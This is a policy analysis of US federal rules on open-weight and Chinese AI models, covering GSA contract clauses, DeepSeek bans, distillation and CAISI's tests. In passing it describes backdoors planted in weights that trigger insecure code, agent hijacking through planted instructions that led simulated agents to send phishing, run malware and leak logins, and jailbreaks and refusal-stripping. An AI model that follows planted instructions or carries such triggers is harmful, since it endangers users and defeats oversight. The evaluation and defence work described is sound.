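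The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) gave the example of a provision that would have required a company to certify, within 30 days of winning a contract, whether anyone had configured the model to comply with foreign rules. Commercial developers don't usually tell their customers this. A contractor using an open-weight model might have only the published documentation to go on.

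GSA issued a revised clause at the end of September, as a policy that officials could use immediately, ahead of a formal rule. It took effect on 19 October, and GSA planned to add it to its largest family of contracts on 6 November. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* sets out three new definitions:

- A **fully open model** has its architecture, weights, code and datasets available for public inspection.
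- An **open-weight model** has public weights, but its training code and data are not public.
- An **open-LLM component** is open-source software that anyone may use, study, change and share.

Contractors do not have to pass the requirements on foreign origin and control down to the suppliers of fully open models or open-LLM components. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) explains that this exception does not cover open-weight models. Ai2's Olmo 3, published with its data and code, should qualify, but Llama should not, even though GSA had promoted it to every agency a year earlier.

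The distinction makes some sense because outsiders who can inspect the training data and code are more likely to find foreign influence. Its practical effect may be small. The clause now defines a subcontractor as a company that supplies something in connection with the contract and handles government data. A developer that only posts weights on a website does neither, so the clause's duties probably don't pass down to it. Nvidia had asked for roughly this result when it wrote that duties "should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

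The contractor remains responsible for the model it delivers. It must report within seven days any material change that significantly weakens the model's safeguards or makes its answers less truthful. This requirement suits a downloaded model fairly well, because the contractor knows when it has changed the weights. The clause also lets the government run its own automated tests and stop using a model at any time. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) found that some earlier commenters were relieved by the new text but still worried about how it would work in practice.

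### The Anthropic dispute and self-hosted models

In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had sought assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) places GSA's first draft of the AI clause in the aftermath of this "very public breakup". That draft would have required vendors to license their systems for "any lawful Government purpose" and prohibited the systems from refusing requests because of vendor policies.

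A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

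The majority's reasoning strengthens the case for models that agencies run themselves. If the danger is that a developer might alter or withdraw a model during an operation, running a copy on a military server with no connection to the developer removes most of that danger. The agency can also fine-tune the model to remove refusals that interfere with its work. With a closed service, it has to negotiate that freedom in a contract, and Anthropic would not agree to it.

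This is mainly an argument for holding the weights, though, and the Los Alamos installation suggests that an agency can sometimes hold a closed model's weights. Open weights also let an agency choose another contractor without asking the developer. The license can still restrict use, as Llama's did by forbidding military use before Meta made an exception. A permissive license such as Apache 2.0 avoids that problem.

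Self-hosting would not protect an agency from restrictions imposed by its own government either. If the Pentagon designated the developer of an open-weight model as a supply-chain risk, the downloaded copies would keep working, but officials might have to stop using them. A developer could also have hidden unwanted behavior in the weights during training, and running the model on a secure machine would not remove it.

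An agency that removes the developer's influence also loses the developer's monitoring for misuse. If it strips out the model's refusals, it has to decide what its employees may ask and enforce those limits itself.

### Control and cost against support and performance

Meta's *Accelerating AI Adoption Across the Federal Government* (2025) says agencies can build and deploy applications with Llama "for free". GSA promised only "a lower cost", which is more realistic but not certain.

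A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, which leaves little room for the work itself, so an agency might rent two. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier, running both all year would cost:

2 chips × $2 × 8,760 hours ≈ $35,000

If 10,000 employees each used 5,000 tokens a day for 250 working days, their agency would use 12.5 billion tokens a year. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, a hosted service would charge $12,500. The agency would need to use about 35 billion tokens a year to recover the cost of the chips alone, and one engineer's salary would be far more than the chips cost. Self-hosting makes more sense when many offices share a system or use it heavily. Vendors can also undercut it for a while. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered the government a year of access to their chatbots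 for $1.

Low introductory prices are one reason to worry about dependence on a vendor. The July letter supporting open weights, which had more than 230 signatories by August, warned that organizations tied to one provider could lose the knowledge they had built up. It also argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. An agency that has fine-tuned an open-weight model keeps the fine-tuned model when a contract ends.

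The data-protection argument for open models is strongest for records that must never leave an agency's own network. For less sensitive work, M-25-22 already requires contracts to prohibit vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without consent. Self-hosting keeps data from vendors by technical means instead of by contract, but its protection depends on the agency's own security, and a well-run commercial cloud may be safer than a neglected agency server.

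Attackers can also download the same weights, experiment until they find an input that tricks the model, and then try it on the agency's system. The agency can add filters that attackers cannot see and test its defenses by attacking the model itself. It can hire a contractor to do this work and provide the support that the vendor of a closed model would include. The agency would then depend on a vendor again, but could replace it more easily than one that owned the model.

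Sorting forms, summarizing claims and much scientific work may not require the best model. A team looking for unknown flaws in government software has more reason to want the most capable model available, which for now usually means accepting a closed developer's terms.

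## Federal restrictions on Chinese open-weight models after DeepSeek

By the time GSA drafted its rules on foreign AI, agencies had spent more than a year trying to keep models from the Chinese company DeepSeek out of federal offices. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office. R1 works through a problem in writing before it answers, as OpenAI's best models then did, and DeepSeek published the weights under a license that lets anyone use, change and sell them. Within a week, DeepSeek's free app topped Apple's US download chart, and on 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry.

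The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, partly to slow its development of models like R1. Yet DeepSeek said that the final training run of V3, the base model for R1, had cost only $5.6 million. Federal employees had also started using DeepSeek's chatbot, including some at the Pentagon who used it for at least two days before the department began blocking it.

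### The app, the hosted service and the weights

DeepSeek's app sends users' prompts to servers in China and can also collect information about their phones. The company's hosted service also sends prompts to China, but without installing DeepSeek's software on users' devices. Running the downloaded weights on an American machine sends no data to DeepSeek.

Downloaded weights carry other risks, such as slanted answers or insecure code. A weights file cannot transmit data by itself, although a model with internet access and permission to use other software could in principle leak data.

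Microsoft also treated DeepSeek's model differently from its app. Days after R1's release, Microsoft began offering the model through its Azure cloud, on its own servers. But in May 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the company did not let employees use DeepSeek's app, because their data might go to China and propaganda might influence the answers.

### Device bans and the defense law

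Four days after the release, the Navy told personnel by email not to use DeepSeek for work or personal tasks. NASA barred it from agency devices and networks on 31 January. In March, Commerce Department bureaus told staff not to open DeepSeek's apps or websites on government devices.

The bans needed no new law because agencies decide what employees may run on government equipment. They suited DeepSeek's app and hosted service, which an agency can block by deleting the program and blocking the web address. But R1's weights were also available on Hugging Face and American clouds. A Commerce employee who used R1 through Azure would not have opened a DeepSeek app or website.

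Congress went further for the military in the defense authorization act for 2026, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025. The act requires the Defense Department to remove "covered" AI from its systems and devices, including anything developed by DeepSeek or its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer. It also bars contractors from using such AI on defense contracts, though the department can grant waivers, for example for research.

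Because this ban depends on who developed the model, it covers downloaded weights as well as the app. The Pentagon can block a website centrally, but it has to rely on contractors to find DeepSeek's weights in their products. A coding assistant might contain a fine-tuned copy under another name, and the company selling the assistant may have bought that component from another supplier.

The Pentagon also keeps a list of companies it considers to be helping China's military. In June 2026 it added Alibaba, the developer of Qwen, bringing the list to 188 entities, according to WNYC's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD*. Listed companies can still do business in the United States. A separate law bars the Pentagon from buying from them, but an American company can download Qwen without a contract with Alibaba.

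### The order to civilian agencies

On 24 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they had. It did not publish the order until 20 October, as Nagle (2026) noted in *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*. DHS acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which allows such orders after an interagency council reviews the evidence. The order does not cover national security systems. It also does not stop private businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek, as The Korea Times (2026) noted in *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*.

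Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) sets out the department's reasons, most of which concern the app and the hosted service. DHS wrote that DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives the intelligence services wide access to companies' systems, and that DeepSeek collects personal information when people create accounts. It also cited research that found critical flaws in the iPhone app. About the weights, DHS wrote only that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

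The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the Chinese government censors. An agency running that version on its own servers sends nothing to China, but it would apparently still have to remove the model or ask for an exception. It is less clear whether the order covers a model that another company trained on R1's answers, since that model may contain none of R1's weights.

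Agencies had 60 days to request exceptions from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of DHS. If that period began on 24 July, it ended on 22 September, four weeks before the order became public. Agencies presumably had the order in July, but a small software company selling them a product built on R1 may not have known about it. In the meantime, DHS encouraged agencies to monitor their network traffic for unusual data transfers. Such monitoring is a sensible precaution for the app but does much less about a model that writes bad code.

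China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction" and said that Chinese AI companies provide safe and reliable services, according to China Economic Net's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

DHS named only DeepSeek and its affiliates, so the order leaves agencies free to use Moonshot's Kimi or Alibaba's Qwen if their other rules allow it. Two proposals in Congress would change that. The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on 1 October, would stop agencies from buying or using models developed by "foreign entities of concern", or software that relies on such models, with exceptions that include security research (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). The Senate's defense bill for 2027 would require the Pentagon to prohibit models from a longer list of Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Moonshot,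 Tencent and Huawei.

The Senate bill also covers "derivative models", meaning those whose weights or training data come substantially from a restricted model. These include models made by fine-tuning, quantization, merging or distillation. Investigators can often recognize a fine-tuned copy by comparing its weights with the original's. A distilled model has its own weights, so investigators would have to rely on the developer's records or on similarities in the text the two models produce. Both proposals were still pending when Zhou wrote in mid-October.

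### The advisory on distillation

Officials also objected to how Chinese companies build their models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (Fox News, *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*). OSTP director Kratsios made similar accusations against foreign companies in an April memo (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*).

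In July the White House accused Moonshot of distillation while defending open-weight models in general. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) suggested that this distinction could let the government act against Chinese companies without broadly restricting open weights.

On 8 September, in a joint advisory on distillation (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". According to the advisory, the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers, sent requests through resellers that hid who was asking, and switched to another route when a provider blocked one. Some requests were meant to extract a model's written reasoning.

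The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. "Billions of tokens" could be enough for distillation to have mattered a lot, though the figure doesn't establish how much it did. Even 10 billion would be less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained V3, but a developer needs far fewer examples to teach a trained model to reason than to train one from nothing. DeepSeek itself used about 800,000 examples from R1 and V3 to turn smaller Qwen and Llama models into capable reasoners.

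The advisory is not binding. It recommends defenses to the organizations whose models are being copied, but does not address weights that Chinese companies have already published. Anthropic introduced its own defenses in October. It restricted users' ability to edit earlier parts of a conversation, since such edits can be used to extract a model's reasoning, and began charging for some suspicious requests even when they returned nothing useful. According to Zhou, Anthropic said outsiders could extract 90% to 99% less reasoning text as a result. If that is accurate, the measures could slow the development of the next Chinese models.

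The Commerce Department also tried to limit Chinese AI companies' computing power. On 16 November it issued a rule to stop them from using advanced American chips remotely. The House Select Committee on the CCP welcomed the rule in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). This rule, too, affects only models that the companies have yet to train.

### What officials considered and dropped

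None of these measures stopped private American companies from running Chinese weights. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that officials considered four measures in 2025 that would have done so or come close, but that colleagues who wanted to keep regulation from stifling innovation blocked all of them.

BIS uses the Entity List to require licenses for exports to particular foreign companies. An interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek in 2025, but Commerce never published the listing, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. A senior State Department official had told Reuters that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence services and had tried to get restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia.

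The Commerce Department's Entity List controls what Americans send to a listed company, and downloading public weights doesn't involve sending the company anything. Axios therefore overstated the legal effect when it wrote that listing Chinese laboratories would effectively cut off American access to them without a license. Commerce added Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, to the list the week before R1's release. The company has kept publishing open-weight models, and Americans can still lawfully download them.

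A listing can still make companies cautious. After Commerce listed Huawei in 2019, some American firms stopped working with it in technical standards groups until Commerce wrote an exemption a year later. A bank's lawyers might likewise advise against using a listed company's model, even though that would be legal.

DeepSeek's addition to the Entity List seems to have stalled over concerns about trade as well as innovation. Officials were weighing trade risks with Beijing, according to Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026). CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) found that BIS did not add any companies to the Entity List between October 2025 and 26 June 2026, though it had added companies every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024.

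**Supply-chain rules.** In the summer of 2025, the Commerce Department circulated draft rules that would have directly targeted Chinese open models. Their likely legal basis was a 2019 executive order that lets Commerce block Americans from buying, installing or using foreign technology that poses an undue security risk. Of the four measures, only these rules could have made it illegal for a private company to keep running weights it already had.

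Commerce might not have gone so far. When it used this power against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in 2024, it banned sales and updates but did not penalize people who kept using the software. That worked reasonably well because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, whereas a downloaded model keeps working. The 2019 order also rests on an emergency powers law that exempts "informational materials". Federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok, and a company could argue that published weights are information too.

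**A security advisory.** The NSA and the White House's cyber office considered warning companies about Chinese AI laboratories. Agencies need no special legal power to publish advice, and nobody has to follow it. An advisory is the only one of the four options that could help someone already running the weights, by explaining how to test them and which systems to keep them away from. Officials set it aside over concern about market effects, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*. The September 2026 advisory is for the companies that Chinese developers copy from, not the customers who use the copies.

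**Liability for American hosts.** A draft executive order would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Trump would have needed statutory authority to impose these conditions on private companies, and the same emergency powers law is the obvious source.

A cloud company cannot honestly guarantee that any large model is secure, so most would probably have stopped offering Chinese ones. Customers could then have downloaded the weights and run them without the cloud company's security staff, which might well have been riskier for a small business.

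### Where the measures stood in December 2026

The idea of a ban came back in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios reported that some of the officials who had resisted restrictions, including Sriram Krishnan, had left, and that those most worried about security had gained influence. A senior official told reporters there was "plenty of ongoing work" on open models, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open source AI models*. Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration "seems certain" to add Chinese technology companies to the Entity List.

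It had made no such listing over distillation by 15 October, when Zhou checked, and none appears to have followed by early December. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that in August officials were still negotiating limits on the use of Chinese models, separately from the framework for testing new American ones.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | App and DeepSeek's hosted service | Downloaded weights |
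|---|---|---|---|
| Agency device bans, 2025 | In force, or overtaken by broader rules | Blocked on government devices | Mostly missed |
| Defense authorization act for 2026 | In force | Banned for the military and on defense contracts | The same |
| DHS order | In force | Banned in civilian agencies | Banned there, including in third-party products |
| Distillation advisory | Published | No effect | No effect |
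| Entity List, for DeepSeek | Approved but apparently unpublished | No direct ban on use | No direct ban on use |
| Supply-chain rules | Not adopted | Could ban private use | Could ban private use |
| Liability for American hosts | Not adopted | No effect | Would discourage American clouds from offering them |

Beijing could also limit the supply of Chinese models. Uren reported that it was weighing export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. Americans would keep the versions they had already downloaded but might not get later ones.

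### The dispute over private use

The security argument that applies most directly to downloaded weights is that they may contain a backdoor. A developer can train a model to behave normally until it encounters a trigger, such as a particular phrase or customer's name, and then to write insecure code. Nobody can find such a backdoor by reading the weights, and testers may never try the right trigger. A person familiar with the government's discussions told Axios that officials wanted to draw attention to possible backdoors of this kind.

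There is some evidence of politically linked flaws in R1's code, but not of a deliberate backdoor. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that R1, run from its downloaded weights, wrote vulnerable code about 19% of the time on ordinary prompts and about 27% of the time when the prompt mentioned that the customer was in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was probably an unintended effect of training R1 to follow Chinese political rules. The finding is still a good reason not to use R1 for sensitive programming.

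Officials also worry about dependence. American companies are using more Chinese open models because they are cheap and, since Kimi K3, nearly as good as the best American ones. Relying on a downloaded model is less risky than relying on a hosted service, since nobody can switch off the downloaded copy. But companies that built products around Qwen would still face an expensive change if Alibaba stopped publishing new versions.

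Closed laboratories also complain that distillation lets rivals cheaply copy abilities that were expensive to develop. Anthropic adds that models built this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. That may be true, but it matters less for open-weight models than for hosted ones, since users can strip the safeguards from any open-weight model. A stronger objection is that distillation may make a dangerous ability public months earlier. Just Security also argues for government action to keep copied abilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems. Both concerns are good reasons to prevent distillation, but weaker reasons to stop an American company from using the finished model, since the Chinese military would have it either way.

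David Sacks, who by July 2026 was an outside adviser to the White House, thinks the real motive is commercial. He wrote that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". Another person close to the administration told Axios that these laboratories or their allies brought officials an idea for a ban every three to five months. The companies stand to gain, but that doesn't make their security claims wrong. They also don't all take the same position. OpenAI, one of the two companies Axios expected to benefit most from a ban, signed the July letter supporting open weights.

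The letter's 32 original signatories argue that open models create competition among cloud companies and chipmakers as well as among model developers. A business can use a small, cheap model for routine work and pay for a leading one only when necessary. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Xinhua reports that the signatories want policymakers to address unlawful copying by distillation through targeted laws and contracts, because developers also use distillation for ordinary purposes such as testing their own models. The Business Software Alliance made a similar argument about cost when it lobbied Congress in December, according to Dille.

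Most of this defends open weights in general, and someone could accept all of it and still want Americans to use American models. The disagreement then depends largely on whether good American models exist. Axios judged in July that powerful American alternatives were "still limited at best". Reflection AI has since released its first, Beam, which has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion at a time. As such models improve, a restriction on Chinese ones would burden American companies less, but more of those companies would also switch voluntarily.

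The signatories' point about defense applies to Chinese models in particular. Criminals anywhere can download Kimi, and American security teams need to run it to learn how it could help an attacker. A ban on private use would need a broad exception for those teams.

A ban would also be hard to enforce. The Commerce Department could make Hugging Face and the large cloud providers remove Chinese models, and big companies would probably comply. But the department would have little chance of finding a copy on a private server, or of proving that a renamed and fine-tuned model was based on Qwen. The companies most likely to comply are also the best able to test a model before using it.

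## Government tests of Chinese open-weight models

CAISI was testing Chinese models while other agencies argued over banning them. The Action Plan directed the center to study leading Chinese models and publish evaluations of how far they censor answers or repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the plan also gave the center the broader task of assessing what American and rival systems can do, how many people use the foreign ones, and what security flaws or foreign influence come with them.

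### How CAISI tests a downloaded model

Open weights make these tests fairly easy to run. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the Chinese models' weights from Hugging Face and ran the models on its own cloud servers. It accessed the closed American models through APIs.

Z.ai did not have to agree to the test, and it could not see the questions or change the model partway through. The results also apply to the file an American business would download. The center warns that the Chinese companies' hosted services may behave differently, especially on security.

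To check its setup, the center repeated some of Z.ai's own tests and compared the scores. For the mathematics tests, it used a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower without that prompt.

The main drawback is that the results come weeks after a model's release. CAISI published its results on GLM-5.2 a month after Z.ai released the model, and took five weeks for an earlier model from Moonshot. By then, a bad result can discourage customers from using a model but cannot prevent its release.

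### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

CAISI published its first evaluation under the plan on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Of the four American models, only gpt-oss has open weights. The 19 benchmarks included public tests and private ones that CAISI built with academics and other agencies.

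Each of the main figures rests on a different comparison:

| Subject | DeepSeek model | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | V3.1, the most capable | The best American model | American model ahead on almost every benchmark, solving over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking |
| Cost | V3.1 | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average for similar performance on 13 benchmarks |
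| Agent hijacking | R1-0528, the most secure | American frontier models | R1-0528 was 12 times more likely on average to follow malicious instructions |
| Malicious requests, using a common jailbreak | R1-0528 | American reference models | R1-0528 responded to 94%, the American models to 8% |
| Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek's models | American reference models | DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading ones |
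| Downloads | DeepSeek's models | January 2025 | Up nearly 1,000% |

NIST's announcement does not name the cheaper American model, but Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as GPT-5-mini.

The capability gap varied widely by task. In scores that CAISI republished that December, GPT-5 solved 73.5% of the hacking exercises in Cybench, and V3.1 solved 40%. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Opus 4 scored 66.7% and V3.1 scored 54.8%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, the best American model led by barely one point.

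The two security results are easy to confuse because 94% is also about 12 times 8%. Agent hijacking endangers an honest user who gives a model access to email or other tools, because the model may follow instructions that an outsider has planted in the material it reads. In CAISI's simulated offices, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and leaked login details. The 94% figure covers harmful requests made by users themselves, and only when they use a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals. It is therefore not the share of malicious requests that R1-0528 would normally answer.

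A rise of nearly 1,000% means downloads grew almost elevenfold, but it is measured from the month in which DeepSeek released R1 and became widely known. CAISI's December figures are more informative. In its first month, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads from Hugging Face as R1 in its own first month, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss, an American open model. Gpt-oss must therefore have had more than twice as many early downloads as R1. Downloads are a rough measure, since one company may download a model repeatedly and another may serve thousands of people from one copy.

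Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick summed up the evaluation as showing that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind."

### The evaluations that followed

| Published | Model | What CAISI tested | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | Hacking, software, science, mathematics, censorship | The most capable Chinese model at its release, but only modestly better than V3.1. Heavily censored in Chinese |
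| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields, and cost | About eight months behind the American frontier. Usually cheaper than the closest American model |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | General ability, hacking, agent hijacking, safeguards | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Resisted every public hijacking attack |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot), with the UK institute | Hacking | Better than GLM-5.2, but well below the leading American models |
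| By November 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Hacking, among possible other subjects | The most capable open-weight model at hacking so far |

The Kimi K3 assessment was unusual because it was published before the model's weights. Moonshot offered the model as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. According to NIST, the hosting arrangements limited the testers to selected evaluations.

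One of these, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious outcome is for the model to run code of its choosing on the target. K3 never did this, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

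K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and had a route deliberately built in for the attacker, so the result is weak evidence that K3 could attack a well-protected company. However, the testers concluded that K3 could attack a small, neglected network by itself once someone had given it initial access.

Models that trail the frontier can still be used to cause harm. In a joint report with the Select Committee on the CCP, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites public reports that an attacker used a tool running on a DeepSeek model to breach several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions around the start of October.

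Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is long enough for a quick test of a hosted model. Japan's AI safety institute later found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing exploits as the model before it, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

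### How far behind the Chinese models are

Benchmarks differ in difficulty, so CAISI can't simply average the scores. It borrows a method from school examinations, item response theory, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. The chance that a model solves a task depends on the difference between the two. CAISI then puts ability on a scale where:

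ratio of the odds of success = 10^(difference in points ÷ 400)

CAISI (2026) scored V4 at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4's. On a task that V4 has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

The center converts a gap in points into months by finding when American models reached the same level. V4 was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 had matched American models that were only two months old.

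| Chinese model | American model of similar ability | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, hacking only | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |

CAISI gave no estimate in months for the 2025 models, and the fall from eight months to six may overstate how much Chinese models caught up. The GLM-5.2 assessment gives scores for both GLM-5.2 and V4 on eight tests. GLM-5.2 led by about seven points on hacking exercises, but the two were within roughly two points of each other on the other seven tests. CAISI had also changed the mix of tests, which may account for some of the apparent gain. V4's evaluation included abstract reasoning, where it scored 46% against 79% for GPT-5.5, while the GLM-5.2 assessment lists no test of that kind.

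The evidence that the gap has narrowed is stronger for hacking. UK AISI, the British institute that worked with CAISI on Kimi K3, separately estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking, down from six to ten months in 2025.

The House committees argue that it is no longer safe to assume a six-month lag in areas such as hacking. They cite an American developer's finding in September that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Claude Mythos Preview, which had appeared five months earlier. That gap is only slightly shorter than the assumed lag. It matters more that anyone could now download a model comparable at building exploits, because Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release.

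### Chinese origin or open weights

When CAISI compares a downloaded Chinese model with a closed American one, the models differ in at least two ways. A poor result could come from the country, from the way the developer released the model, or from something else, such as how much the developer spent on safety training. The 2025 evaluation had one American open-weight model that could help separate these explanations. Its scores, as percentages, were:

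| Test | Best closed American model | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 87.7 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
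| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

DeepSeek V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight. The American model did respectably for its much smaller size, but the result doesn't fit Lutnick's summary. CAISI had mostly measured how far closed American models led other developers' open ones. A business that needed to hold the weights could not choose GPT-5, and for many tasks DeepSeek's model was more capable than gpt-oss.

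The security comparison is harder to interpret because NIST's announcement gives a single average for the American models and does not show how gpt-oss did on its own. For hijacking, the announcement refers to "frontier" American models, which may exclude gpt-oss.

GLM-5.2 is Chinese and has open weights, yet none of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it. It also refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used jailbreaks. It did less well against attacks that CAISI tailored to it, resisting them longer than the other open models but not as long as the closed American ones. DeepSeek's weakness in 2025 therefore can't have been an inevitable result of its Chinese origin or open weights. More likely, DeepSeek had put less work into resisting these attacks.

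CAISI then stopped including American open models in its main score tables. The tables for V4 and GLM-5.2 compare Chinese models with closed American ones. CAISI describes the lag as a gap between China and the United States, while the British institute describes much the same lag as a gap between open and closed models. Adding a recent American open model, such as Reflection AI's Beam, would help show which description is better.

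### Whether hosted safeguards favor closed models

CAISI treated the filters around closed models differently depending on what it wanted to know.

In 2026, it tested capability using versions of the American models with the filters switched off, because a refusal would make a capable model look weak. This makes the comparison reasonably fair, though all the models kept their trained refusals.

When CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards, it ran the American models with their filters on, while the Chinese models had none. This setup favors the closed models. GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but the filters may explain some of the difference. CAISI says it wanted to match what people actually use. The public gets Opus and GPT with filters, while someone who runs GLM-5.2 gets only the weights.

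That is a sensible way to compare the products as supplied, but the results do not show which developer trained its model better, or how GLM-5.2 would behave in a hospital that runs it behind its own filters.

The tests also understate the risks of open-weight models because CAISI left every model's trained refusals in place, and anyone with the weights can remove them. CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. Even with its refusals in place, the model never declined to help on ten exploit-building tasks, which lacked the openly malicious wording of the requests it refused.

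The jailbreak and hijacking scores are important to a company building a customer service chatbot, because its customers can type prompts but cannot alter the weights. These scores are much less informative about the threat from a criminal who has the weights, for which the capability scores matter more.

### Cost and censorship

The 2025 announcement said that DeepSeek's models cost more than "comparable U.S. models", based on a comparison with one American model, GPT-5-mini. That was a fair choice, because a buyer would reasonably look for the cheapest model that does the job, but the comparison doesn't show that American models in general were cheaper.

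The cost result reversed within eight months. CAISI looked for an American model that was about as capable as V4 and not much more expensive per token, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

The range is wide partly because the two companies price tokens differently:

| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
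|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Input the service has stored from earlier | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

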